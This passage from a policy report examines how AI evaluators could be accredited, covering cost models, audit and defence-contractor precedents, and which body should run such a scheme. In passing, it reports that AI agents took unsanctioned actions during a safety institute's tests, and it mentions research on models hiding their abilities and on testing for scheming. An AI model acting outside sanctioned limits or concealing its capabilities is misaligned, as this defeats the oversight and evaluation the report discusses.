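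The cases are more useful if AI evaluators are compared with TRUSTe and TÜV, the checkers others relied on, rather than with the website or the implant maker. Both checkers missed problems that a closer look might have found, and TÜV did so despite a member state having designated it as competent to assess manufacturers. PIP is therefore a warning about accreditation itself. Patients could take the designation as a sign of TÜV's competence, but it did not make TÜV look inside an implant. An accredited AI evaluator could also be competent and fail to look closely, unless the accreditor sets minimum requirements for each evaluation and checks some of the work afterwards.

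GAO's method would suit a trusted-vendor scheme. Someone independent of the scheme could invent an evaluator, with a website, plausible CVs and a sample report, and see whether it got onto the list. Twenty such applications would be conspicuous in so small a field, but one or two a year might not be. At that rate, the evidence would build up slowly. Even if the scheme refused the first five fakes, its true rate of admitting them could still be as high as 45%, by the formula used earlier for false alarms. A fake firm can test only how the scheme checks paperwork. Testing an accreditor that watches applicants at work would require recruiting a real team to carry out a deliberately careless evaluation.

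## Competition between evaluators and the cost to users

Testing applicants on models with planted faults and watching them work would make a list of evaluators more reliable, but these checks cost money. A small evaluator that can't afford them may leave the market, and the remaining firms can then charge more. Even light schemes attract this objection. A coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce complained that AB 1405, which has no entry test, would create "anti-competitive burdens", according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations. How much a scheme harms competition depends on how many evaluators there were before it and whether the ones it drives out were competent.

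### A large industry with a small core

The UK market for AI assurance looks crowded. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employed 12,572 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy. About 60% were small or medium-sized. If a scheme drove out four of the 524, buyers would hardly notice.

But most of the 524 are not independent evaluators. The total includes 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 businesses that mainly use AI themselves, which leaves 84 specialists. Much of what all four groups sell is advice, training and help with procedures. The UK government wrote in its 2025 roadmap that third-party providers make up a relatively small part of the market. However, an official study in 2023 found only 17 specialists, so new firms seem to enter quickly, though different ways of counting may explain part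 of the increase.

Far fewer organisations can test frontier models, and they lack staff more than money. METR has $71 million in new commitments but fewer than 50 full-time staff, CNBC reported. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how well models do industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability lab at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the ecosystem is "not robust enough right now".

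These organisations also compete with each other less than their number suggests. A developer worried about pathogens would go to SecureBio, and one worried about scheming would go to Apollo Research. Vals AI would be a poor substitute for either. If one specialist left the market, some developers might have only one suitable evaluator, or none.

### Who receives each bill

A scheme creates costs in three places: the body that runs it, the evaluators that join it, and the developers that hire them.

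California's Government Operations Agency expected the July 2025 version of AB 1405 to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, which gives some idea of the cost of a self-declaration registry. The money would pay for an online platform, staff, data management and complaint handling, but not for anyone to assess an auditor's skill. The estimate is equal to between about 37% and 74% of METR's total contributions in 2024. It was for an earlier version of the bill, so the registry that California eventually opens may cost more or less.

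The same version let the agency charge an enrolment fee up to its reasonable administrative costs. If 50 auditors enrolled and their fees covered the whole budget, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A scheme that checks almost nothing can therefore still be expensive to join if only a few members share its costs.

Even if an accreditation scheme charges no fee, evaluators spend staff time on the application and may have to improve their security or record-keeping to pass.

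The price of hiring a listed evaluator then includes some of the cost of joining, plus whatever profit competition allows. Adding all three bills together would count some money more than once, because a fee the scheme charges an evaluator may be included in the price the evaluator charges a developer.

### How many evaluators the market can support

A standard economic model of entry can show how a joining cost affects the number of evaluators and their prices. In the model, specialities lie around a circle of circumference 1, with biology at one point, cybersecurity at another and deception at a third. The circle has $N$ equally good evaluators, spaced evenly, and $M$ contracts a year, also spread evenly. Hiring an evaluator at distance $x$ from the job costs the developer an extra $tx$, because the evaluator has to learn the subject and its results are less useful.

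Each evaluator charges a markup over the direct cost of doing the work. If one evaluator charges a markup $m$ and its neighbours charge $m^*$, it wins the jobs on each side up to the distance $x$ at which a developer is indifferent:

$$m+tx=m^*+t\left(\frac{1}{N}-x\right)$$

If an evaluator raises its markup by £1, it earns £1 more on each contract it keeps but loses $M/t$ contracts to its neighbours. When all evaluators charge the same price, each has $M/N$ contracts, and the gain equals the loss when the markup is $t/N$. Prices therefore fall as the number of evaluators rises, because each evaluator has closer substitutes.

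Firms keep entering until the markup just covers the fixed cost $F$ of staying in business for a year:

$$\frac{M}{N}\times\frac{t}{N}=F,\quad\text{so}\quad N=\sqrt{\frac{tM}{F}}$$

Suppose that $t$ is £1 million, there are 100 contracts a year, and each evaluator has fixed costs of £250,000. The market then supports 20 evaluators, with a markup of £50,000. If accreditation adds £140,625 a year to each evaluator's fixed costs, only 16 can cover them, and the markup rises to £62,500.

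| Case | Fixed cost per evaluator | Contracts a year | Evaluators | Markup per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration at no cost | £250,000 | 100 | 20 | £50,000 |
| Accreditation at £140,625 a year | £390,625 | 100 | 16 | £62,500 |
| The same accreditation, with more work | £390,625 | 156 | 20 | £50,000 |
| Accreditation at £30,000 a year | £280,000 | 100 | 19 | £52,900 |

Contracts would have to increase by 56% to bring the number of evaluators back to 20. The £140,625 figure is deliberately high and was chosen to make the answer a whole number. An accreditation that cost £30,000 a year would reduce the number of evaluators by about one.

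Across 100 contracts, developers pay £1.25 million more in markups. The 16 evaluators spend £2.25 million on accreditation, but having four fewer firms saves £1 million in basic fixed costs. Developers are also further from their evaluators on the circle, which raises the average cost of a poor match from £12,500 to £15,625 per contract. The full extra cost is therefore £15,625 per contract, or about £1.56 million in total.

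That money reduces the number of bad evaluations. In the invented pool from earlier, declarations gave a list that was 60% competent, and a good outside check raised this to 87%. If developers picked at random from each list, the check would mean 27 fewer contracts in every 100 going to an incompetent evaluator, and each one avoided would cost about £58,000. This seems cheap if a bad evaluation could leave a dangerous capability undetected. The premature check raised the competent share only to 68%, so each bad evaluation avoided would cost about £200,000. The quality of the check affects this cost more than the exact number of evaluators does.

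The model understates some losses. It spaces the remaining evaluators evenly after four leave, but a cybersecurity firm can't simply move into biology when the biology specialist closes. It also leaves out the value of having a second evaluator available to repeat a disputed test. In the model, anyone with enough money can enter, but Barnes's difficulty in hiring suggests that new firms would bid up the pay of the same few researchers. An accreditor would recruit its assessors from that group too, leaving fewer people to test models.

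### From the developer's bill to the user's

Suppose a developer commissions one evaluation a year and passes the extra £12,500 markup on to its users in full. With 10 million users, each would pay an eighth of a penny more. A specialised medical application with 5,000 users would have to charge each of them £2.50 more a year.

Even ten such evaluations a year would cost the large developer's users just over a penny each, so price is a weak argument against accreditation for mass-market models. For the small developer, ten evaluations would add £25 per user, which might lead it to order fewer tests. Its users would then face both higher prices and more undetected faults.

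A developer won't necessarily pass the whole increase on to its users. If its competitors don't commission evaluations, it may have to accept a lower profit instead. Neither developers nor their users pay directly for METR's work. METR's donors would pay for the accreditation, and some of its researchers would spend part of the year preparing for an assessor.

A shortage of accredited evaluators could cost developers more than the markup. If it delayed a product that earned its developer £100,000 a week, a one-week delay would cost eight times the extra £12,500. The supply of evaluators is therefore as important to developers as the prices evaluators charge.

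### The auditors who left after inspections began

Financial auditing provides evidence about which firms leave the market, a question the model does not cover. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register and inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Until then, the profession had mostly relied on auditors reviewing each other.

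In *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011), Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 auditors, each with fewer than 100 clients registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, stopped auditing such clients after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. That looks like the loss of competition that opponents of accreditation predict, on a much larger scale than four firms out of 20.

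But the auditors that left were worse, on average, than the small auditors that stayed. They were more likely to have avoided peer review or broken the new board's rules, and their review and inspection reports described more severe problems. After a new auditor took over, their former clients also became more likely to receive a going-concern opinion, a warning that a company may not survive. DeFond and Lennox concluded that inspections improved auditing by giving poor auditors a reason to leave.

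One of their measures is partly circular, since an auditor that already planned to leave had little reason to follow the new rules. The change in going-concern opinions is better evidence because it concerns the audits themselves. However, a new auditor may be more cautious with a client it doesn't know. The Act also imposed other duties at about the same time, so inspections may not explain every departure.

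For AI evaluators, which ones leave could matter more than how many. If 12 of the 20 evaluators in the model are competent and the four that leave are all from the other eight, the competent share rises to 75%. If the four are small but competent specialists, it falls to 50%. Inspectors of auditors could compare their files with established auditing standards. If an accreditor of AI evaluators mostly examined paperwork, it would favour firms with good administrators and might well lose the specialists.

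Small auditors left even though a fee on listed companies covered most of the cost of the audit inspections. Preparing for an inspection, or fearing the result, was presumably enough to make them leave. People designing a scheme for AI evaluators should therefore expect some evaluators to leave even if taxpayers or developers pay for the assessments.

### The Pentagon returns to self-assessment

The US defence department recently tried to move a large group of contractors that hold sensitive government information from self-declaration to outside checks, under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). These contractors are like AI evaluators that had vouched for themselves and then needed an outside assessment to keep some of their work.

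The department had good reason to stop relying on contractors' self-declarations. Contractors had been subject to detailed security standards since 2017, and for eight years they mostly reported their own compliance. When the department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022, all ten were breaking the standards, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026). Ten is a small sample, but this result would be unlikely if most declarations were accurate.

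CMMC began with self-assessments in November 2025. From 10 November 2026, many contractors would have needed an assessment by an approved organisation before they could compete for certain contracts. Assessors would read policies and records, interview employees and test some security measures. By late 2025 there were only 92 approved organisations and 633 certified assessors, and the Government Accountability Office warned that the department hadn't shown that these were enough. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported experts' view that the programme needed thousands of assessors, rather than about 100, to shorten waits and lower fees.

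The department, now called the Department of War, suspended the change on 13 July 2026, four months before the deadline. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and stated that CMMC was forcing innovative companies out of defence work. The department also cited "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", according to the law firm Troutman (2026).

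The published costs vary widely because they cover different things. The Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that supports small firms, produced the two highest figures. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, a report on a November congressional hearing, is the source of the quote for a five-person firm.

| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
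|---|---|---|
| The department's, for a small company | About $102,000 | The outside assessment, including about $31,000 for the assessor; the rest is mostly preparation and staff time |
| The SBA's, with an outside assessment | Up to about $593,800 | The total cost of compliance |
| The SBA's, with a self-assessment | Up to about $388,600 | The total cost of compliance |
| A quote to SmartCert, a firm of five people | Just under $200,000 | Preparation, the outside assessor and any repairs needed to pass |

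Judging by the SBA's own figures, nearly two-thirds of the higher total would remain under self-assessment, though the two estimates may describe different kinds of firm. CSIS notes that some critics confuse the price of an outside check with the larger cost of meeting the security standards. The department left that larger cost out of its estimate because contractors were already supposed to meet the standards.

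AI evaluators would face the same two kinds of cost. Suppose the non-profit of six people needs £60,000 of new equipment to keep a developer's model safe. It must spend that money whether it wants to pass an accreditor's inspection or honestly declare that it follows the security guidance. A self-declaration scheme is cheaper partly because some firms can sign without doing what they promise, but the only real saving comes from not checking applicants' work.

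CMMC also gave established contractors an advantage. CSIS points out that a company seeking its first defence contract might have to pay for new systems, training and an assessment before it could bid, while an existing supplier may already have the systems. If developers hired only accredited firms, a new AI evaluator would likewise have to pay for accreditation before it had any clients.

Despite the suspension, contractors still have to meet the security standards, report their scores and affirm their compliance every year, according to *CMMC Updates* (2026), a paper by NCMBC, a business support centre in North Carolina. The department also continues to inspect some of them. NCMBC argues that the accuracy of self-assessments now matters more, since a signed affirmation is a representation to the government. The department has therefore moved to declarations with spot checks. According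 to the November report, the outside-assessment requirement was still on hold four months later.

Some large buyers still want the outside check. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports a survey in which 78.2% of respondents were still working towards certification or already had it. Only 23.3% of the prime contractors, which hire smaller firms as subcontractors, were relaxing their demands. Redspin, which ran the survey, employs CMMC assessors and so has an interest in the result. The percentages are also consistent with a sample of only about 64 organisations. Still, the survey suggests that dropping a government requirement does not always remove its cost.

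CMMC is better evidence about timing and capacity than about the value of outside checks, because the department stopped before most contractors needed one. An accreditor of a few dozen AI evaluators would need far fewer assessors than the Pentagon, but they would need rarer skills, so even a small programme could have a long queue.

The most useful proposal for an AI scheme at the November hearing was to narrow the requirement. Contractors complained that the government marked too much information as sensitive, which forced firms to secure whole systems to protect a few documents. SmartCert's chief executive, Lyndon Lattie, wanted to "aim the bar at the information that matters" instead of lowering it. A trusted-vendor scheme could similarly reserve expensive checks for tests where a mistake could do serious harm, and accept declarations for routine work. A firm that checks whether a shop's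 chatbot gives correct refund information doesn't need the security needed to hold an unreleased frontier model.

The department's $102,000 estimate is for a certification that generally lasts three years, so the annual cost is about $34,000. That is much closer to the model's £30,000 case than to its £140,625 case. If a check on AI evaluators cost about as much, the market would lose one evaluator in 20 instead of four in 20. Annual renewal or a long examination on secret test models would raise the cost.

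### What licensing did to prices and quality

Economists have more evidence about occupational licensing. Its effects should be stronger than those of voluntary accreditation, unless developers refuse to hire anyone unaccredited.

Dentistry is a well-known case because American states set different licensing requirements. Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle, in *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (2000), compared the states' rules with prices and the dental health of new Air Force recruits. Stricter licensing went with higher dental prices and seemed to raise dentists' earnings, but it didn't lead to better dental health. The recruits were young adults, so the study could have missed benefits for older patients with more complicated problems.

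Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and colleagues found a similar result for home improvement in *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020). Customers on a large online platform responded more to reviews than to whether the platform had verified a professional's licence. Stricter licensing rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with higher customer satisfaction. Homeowners can usually tell whether a new kitchen is good, but buyers of an AI evaluation often can't judge its quality. Customer satisfaction would therefore be a poor measure of that quality, and reviews would be a poor substitute for an outside check.

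Midwifery is closer to AI evaluation in that respect. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), by D. Mark Anderson, Ryan Brown and colleagues, found that American laws in the early twentieth century requiring midwives to have a licence reduced deaths among mothers by about 7%. Few women could have judged in advance whether a midwife knew how to prevent an infection, and a mistake could kill them.

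The three studies suggest that strict entry rules often raise prices, but whether they improve quality depends on the trade. Licensing helped most where buyers could not judge the work and errors did great harm, as is true of tests for dangerous capabilities. But a licensing authority could check whether a midwife knew the basic rules of hygiene, and midwives who followed those rules saved lives. AI evaluation has fewer practices that are known to work and that an accreditor can check, so accreditation could raise prices, as licensing did for dentists, without improving evaluations.

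### How an open list can favour famous firms

Self-declaration keeps the cost of entry low, but it can still harm competition. A new evaluator has to find clients, and if the list of evaluators includes everyone who signed a form, being on it doesn't help a careful new firm show that it is better than a careless one.

Suppose a sound evaluation is worth £400,000 to a buyer and a bad one is worth nothing. A careful firm has to charge £300,000 to cover its costs, while a careless firm can charge £150,000. If 60% of listed firms are competent, a buyer who can't tell them apart expects an evaluation to be worth £240,000. The buyer won't pay £300,000 to a firm it doesn't know, so a careful newcomer gets no work. On the list where 87% of firms are competent, the expected value is about £348,000, so the careful newcomer can make a sale.

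A famous firm can avoid this problem because buyers already have another reason to trust it. In focus groups that DSIT reported, members of the public judged technology by shortcuts such as brand familiarity, word of mouth, and certification or kitemarks (quality marks). There were only 35 participants, and a developer's safety team would know more than they did, but the government departments, insurers and business customers that read evaluations may well use similar shortcuts. If they learn little from the official mark, they can still rely on the brand, and a large consultancy with no record of finding hidden capabilities could win work over a specialist that few people outside the field have heard of.

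Buyers that choose on price would cause the problem that Scholl predicts for licensed auditors. Evaluators would compete by leaving work out, even if the list had 20 of them and looked highly competitive.

Accreditation could therefore increase the number of evaluators, despite its cost. If an unknown firm spends £150,000 a year on unpaid demonstrations and discounts to persuade buyers that it is competent, and a £140,625 accreditation makes this spending unnecessary, the firm's fixed costs fall. Developers would also spend less on investigating evaluators. If they spend £22,500 per contract, that is £2.25 million across 100 contracts, enough to accredit 16 evaluators.

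The saving from accreditation depends on whether buyers trust it enough to stop making their own checks. If every developer still sends its own 80-page questionnaire, evaluators pay both for accreditation and for the staff time to answer the questionnaires.

### Fee waivers and compulsory audits

Charging no fee, as Singapore does, is the easiest way to help small evaluators, but the fee is often the smaller part of the cost. The Pentagon estimated that only about 30% of the $102,000 went to the assessor. If the same share of the model's £140,625 was a fee, waiving it would reduce each evaluator's costs by about £43,000 and raise the number of evaluators from 16 to 17. The cost of staff time and preparation would still keep out the other three.

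A fuller subsidy could pay for that time as well. According to CSIS, Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon have grant programmes that can help small manufacturers prepare for CMMC. CSIS also suggests ten-year federal loans. The UK government's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund is for developing new assurance methods, so an evaluator couldn't count on it to cover the cost of joining a scheme.

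Reimbursing every evaluator would be an expensive way to preserve choice. In the model, a fund would have to pay each of the 20 evaluators £140,625 to keep them all in the market, or £2.81 million in total. A levy to cover this would cost developers £28,125 per contract, whereas they would lose £15,625 per contract to higher markups and poorer matches if four evaluators left. In a market with many similar firms, developers would be better off letting some leave. The case for a subsidy is much stronger in a speciality with only one or two evaluators, because losing one could leave developers without a competent second opinion. A scheme could reimburse small firms in those fields and charge large consultancies the full cost.

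Laws that require audits also help, by increasing the number of contracts over which evaluators can spread their costs. In the model, it would take about 56 more contracts a year to support 20 accredited evaluators. If a law covered 15 developers, the top of the range that the drafters of the EU code had in mind, each would have to buy nearly four additional evaluations a year. One annual audit for each developer, like the one Illinois will require, would add only 15 contracts, enough to support about 17 evaluators. Even that may be optimistic, since firms that check compliance, rather than specialists in testing AI models, would do much of the Illinois work.

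Evaluators can't plan on much more than that yet. CNBC reported that two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, a federal bill in which independent verification organisations are a key provision, but a bill alone doesn't bring evaluators contracts. Market forecasts are no firmer. In 2024 the British government estimated that the country's AI assurance market could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035. A year later, it raised that figure in its roadmap to more than £18.8 billion, if Britain removed the barriers to adopting AI.

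A law that makes evaluation compulsory can also increase demand faster than evaluators can meet it. Suppose the law raises the number of contracts to 156 a year, while there are 16 accredited evaluators with enough staff for seven contracts each. They can do 112, so the other 44 have to wait, or developers compete on price for the available places. High prices eventually attract new firms, but a new firm has to hire researchers and then pass the accreditor's check. Until it does, the existing evaluators can charge a markup far above the model's £62,500.

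Officials might respond to a shortage of assessors by granting waivers. CSIS said the Pentagon would probably have needed many of them, and the Government Accountability Office warned that relying on waivers to manage a shortage would undermine CMMC's central purpose. A legislature could instead make the audit duty begin in each field only once the accreditor has approved, say, three unrelated evaluators there with enough staff for the expected work. Developers might then want new evaluators to qualify slowly, since a shortage would postpone their own duty, so the law would also need a deadline after which the state would run the missing tests itself or pay someone else to run them.

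## Who should run the scheme: a safety institute or another body

The body that admits evaluators to a list must know enough to judge them and be independent enough to reject them. Plausible candidates are an AI safety institute, a national accreditation body such as Britain's UKAS, an industry body, and a new regulator for auditors. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| | Safety institute | National accreditation body | Industry body | New audit regulator |
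|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical knowledge | Strong, because it tests frontier models itself | Weak on AI, strong on how to assess a tester | Strong, because its members do the work | None at first |
| Staff | Scarce, and needed for testing | Experienced assessors, plus AI specialists on contract | Mostly borrowed from members | Has to recruit from the same few researchers |
| Independence from companies | Fairly good, though it needs developers' goodwill for access | Good | Poor | Good, if a compulsory levy pays for it |
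| Independence from ministers | Often weak | Fairly good | Good | Depends on who appoints its board |
| Legal power | Usually little | Can withdraw accreditation, but can't stop an evaluator from working | Can expel members | Whatever the legislature grants |
| Recognition abroad | Good contacts, but no system for accepting each other's approvals | Good, through existing agreements | Depends on its reputation | None at first |

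A safety institute would find it harder to recruit enough assessors with the right skills than to pay them. If 40 evaluators applied and each took up 30 days of an assessor's time a year, the work would total 1,200 days, or about six full-time assessors. At $300,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $1.8 million a year. The US institute has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The assessors would therefore take up 18% of the American budget and about 2% of the British one.

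### What an institute knows

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute have tested enough frontier models to recognize a half-hearted evaluation. Researchers there also led the study in which models' abilities were hidden behind a password, a technique that provides most of what an accreditor would need to set a proficiency test.

Institutes also have access to models that other accreditors don't. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that American developers have signed agreements letting the US institute evaluate their models before and after release. An institute and a private evaluator sometimes test the same unreleased model, as the UK institute and Apollo Research did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the evaluator reported that the model couldn't complete a task that the institute had got it to complete that same week, the institute would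 have good evidence that the evaluator had missed something. This comparison would work like a proficiency test on a real model, at little extra cost. It wouldn't catch anything that both had missed, and developers might object to an institute using their models to grade evaluators.

A safety institute can also hold secret information and employ people with security clearance. This is an advantage because judging a test for biological weapons risk may require information that a government won't share with a trade association.

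*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) recommends a limited version of this role, in which safety institutes review other organisations' audits, including the auditors' practices and quality, and point out the best ones. An institute could do that without deciding who gets onto a list.

### Judging its competitors

The objection to an institute running the scheme is that it would decide applications from organisations that do much the same work. It doesn't sell its evaluations, but it competes with private evaluators for researchers and for time with a model in the last days before release. It also has its own methods. The UK institute, for example, created Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations, and its assessors might be more comfortable with applicants who use it. An evaluator that thought the institute's methods were poor would have to say so to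 the people deciding its application.

An institute can also make the mistakes it would have to punish. In July 2026 the UK institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions during its own capability tests, with nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. The disclosure is to its credit, and the experience might make it a better judge of other people's security. But if it refused an evaluator that had suffered two such events, the evaluator would have obvious grounds to complain that the institute had suffered more.

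European law forbids this conflict in older trades. Under EU Regulation 765/2008, each member state appoints a single, non-profit national accreditation body. That body may not offer any service provided by the laboratories, inspectors and certifiers it accredits, sell them consultancy, or own shares in them. It also may not compete with other countries' accreditation bodies, which makes it harder for applicants to seek out a lenient one. Britain kept an amended version of the regulation after leaving the EU, and its national accreditation body is UKAS.

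An institute that tests models would break the first of these rules if it were a national accreditation body. Giving the assessors a separate office and manager wouldn't help, because the ban applies to the whole organisation. The regulation doesn't stop an institute from publishing a list of evaluators outside the official accreditation system, but the reasoning behind the ban still applies. Singapore kept the two jobs apart by giving its programme to the AI Verify Foundation instead of its safety institute.

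The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in June 2026, would have the US institute both evaluate AI systems and license independent verification organisations, as Hujber reported. Every large frontier developer would have to hire at least one licensed organisation for ongoing assessments. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), who is one of the draft's two lead authors, argued that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator. That argument supports using private evaluators, but it doesn't explain why a body that also evaluates models should license them.

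The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the institute, ten times its present budget, and give it the formal congressional authorisation it lacks, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft has since been split into separate bills, and its safety provisions are now in the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the act's sponsor hoped for a hearing in November. Trahan's office said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. The choice of a federal host would then matter even more, because developers would have fewer state schemes to fall back on.

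### Ministers and lawsuits

An accreditor also needs protection from its own government. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the US institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, so the claim is hard to check. The institute has also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The institute's director lost the job in April within days of starting, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent agency now runs it as acting director.

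The Associated Press reported that some people think closeness to the president could bring the institute more money and attention. Those benefits may justify the closeness for a testing programme, but they would not for a list of trusted evaluators, because a developer with friends in the White House could ask for the removal of an evaluator that had embarrassed it.

A body that officially endorses evaluators might also be sued. If a safety institute lists an evaluator that misses a dangerous capability, and someone uses the model to injure people, the victims might sue the institute as well as the evaluator and the developer. French courts made TÜV Rheinland compensate women for failures in its checks on an implant maker. The institute would be one step further from the harm than TÜV was, because it would have approved the evaluator rather than the model.

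English courts have differed on whether inspectors owe a duty to people harmed when something they approved fails. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), the House of Lords held that a society that inspected ships owed no duty to the owners of cargo lost at sea. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had passed a light aircraft as fit to fly did owe a duty to an injured passenger. An important difference was that *Perrett* involved physical injury, which a dangerous model could also cause. No court appears to have ruled on an institute's endorsement of an AI evaluator, so the risk of liability is uncertain. Any host would face that risk, but a government has the most money to pay damages. A legislature could grant the host immunity, but victims would then recover less and the host would have less reason to be careful. Stating exactly what each approval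 covers would protect the host with fewer drawbacks.

### UKAS, BSI and the untested model

UKAS has fewer of these conflicts, and it has already accredited BSI to certify companies' AI management systems. UKAS checks that BSI is competent, impartial and consistent, using ISO/IEC 17021-1, an international standard for certification bodies. BSI then audits companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for governing the development and use of AI, and certifies those that pass.

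Nobody in this chain has to find out what a model can do. BSI's auditor might ask who approves a release, how the company assesses risks and whether it keeps records. A developer could satisfy the auditor by running a weak test for biological risk, filing the result correctly and having the right manager sign it. TÜV's work at the implant factory was limited in the same way.

UKAS's preparation is more encouraging. It set up a technical committee to define good certification of AI management systems, hired specialists on contract, and watched certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India. By about September 2025, seven certifiers were close to accreditation and 12 more had applied, according to UKAS. A general accreditor can evidently hire expertise it lacks. But auditing management systems is a long-established practice, even if AI is a new subject for it. Auditors already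 agree on how to do it, while evaluators who test for scheming have no agreed method.

UKAS accredits testing laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025, which would suit AI evaluators better than the standard it applied to BSI. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to show that its methods work, estimate the uncertainty of its results and check them against outside comparisons such as proficiency tests. An evaluator could in principle apply for a narrow scope, such as measuring whether a model can exploit a defined set of software flaws. UKAS would still need someone to build the test models and judge whether the evaluator had tried hard enough, and a safety institute's knowledge would be most useful for those tasks.

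UKAS charges the organisations it accredits, so it has a commercial interest in accrediting them. It has less incentive to be lenient than TRUSTe had, because it has thousands of other customers and losing a few dozen evaluators would barely affect its income.

### Scale AI and an approval without a review

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute picked Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, which relied on Scale's press release. This is the closest an institute has come to approving a private evaluator. Scale's main business was supplying training data to AI companies, so it already earned money from firms whose models it might test.

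Developers of any size would be able to volunteer for testing by Scale AI, using methods that Scale and the institute had developed together. They could test a model once and choose whether to share the results with safety institutes around the world. Scale said the tests might cover maths, reasoning and coding. In its announcement, it gave no criteria for its selection, no expiry date and no rule about a change of ownership.

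Four months later, Meta, a frontier developer that had been Scale's customer since 2019, took a 49% stake for $14.3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025). Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left for Meta but kept his seat on Scale's board. Writing for Scale in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, Lennon and Levinson (2025) said that the company remained independent. They said that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or other customers' confidential information, and that directors would recuse themselves from decisions where they had a conflict of interest. An antitrust scholar noted in Stanford CIS's *Meta's $14.8 billion Scale AI deal latest test of AI partnerships* that the stake carried no votes.

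These protections mostly concern leaks and control, and do little about leniency. Scale had a reason to be lenient even without instructions from Meta, because Meta was a large customer and part-owner whose models Scale might have to criticise. Meta's rivals worried that Scale would be harder on them or learn too much about their unreleased models. Illinois's ban on financial interests would bar Scale from auditing Meta.

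The arrangement survived, and Korea's safety institute signed its own memorandum with Scale in October 2025, covering joint research, benchmarks and adversarial testing (Scale AI, 2025). Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) cites the company's American partnership and urges the government to commission tests from outside evaluators, work that Scale would like to do itself.

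In October 2026 the American partnership produced its first benchmark, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the partnership's contract as a joint research and development agreement. The government chose chemistry, and Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. The best models answered roughly 67% correctly, and models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

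That looks like useful research, but it isn't much like accreditation. The label "authorised" came from a company's press release about a research contract, and 20 months later the public result was a benchmark. FedScoop mentions no developer that used the voluntary testing service.

Neither Scale nor the institute appears to have announced a review of Scale's position after Meta acquired its stake. The institute may have done one privately, and there is no sign that Meta influenced DualChem. Still, a buyer who remembered the February headline could not tell whether the approval took account of Meta's stake. The Commerce Secretary had also renamed the institute that June, so the buyer might not have known whom to ask.

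A trusted-vendor scheme could prevent this by suspending an evaluator's approval whenever a developer acquires more than, say, 5% of it. The suspension would apply to evaluations of that developer and its competitors, and would last until the host had reviewed the evaluator again. California's registry gives auditors 90 days to report a material change, which is a long time for a change as large as the sale of a 49% stake.

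### Industry bodies and an auditor of auditors

An industry body could start sooner than any of the others. The AI Evaluator Forum has already produced AEF-1, and its members understand the work. But according to NPR, its chair, Conrad Stosz, is also head of governance at Transluce, an evaluator that would presumably want to be on the list. Members would be assessing organisations in a field of a few dozen, where almost everyone is a rival, a partner or a former colleague. The developers' own body, the Frontier Model Forum, would be a worse choice because the companies being tested would decide who was fit to test them. CREST shows that an industry body can run assessments and discipline its members, but it has many more members and serves a much older trade.

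Brundage and colleagues prefer a new non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on America's Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It would write standards, subject to final approval by the government, and could revoke accreditation. They would put it outside the civil service so that it can "innovate at the pace of the private sector". In the meantime, they want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for published assessments of auditors' quality, which could start without a new law.

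NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that collected public comments on AI accountability, recorded proposals for audit oversight boards that would train auditors, among other things. It described the model used in finance, in which private bodies lead on standards and regulators supervise them, as "relatively effective". Small auditors left the market after inspections began, which is some evidence for that view.

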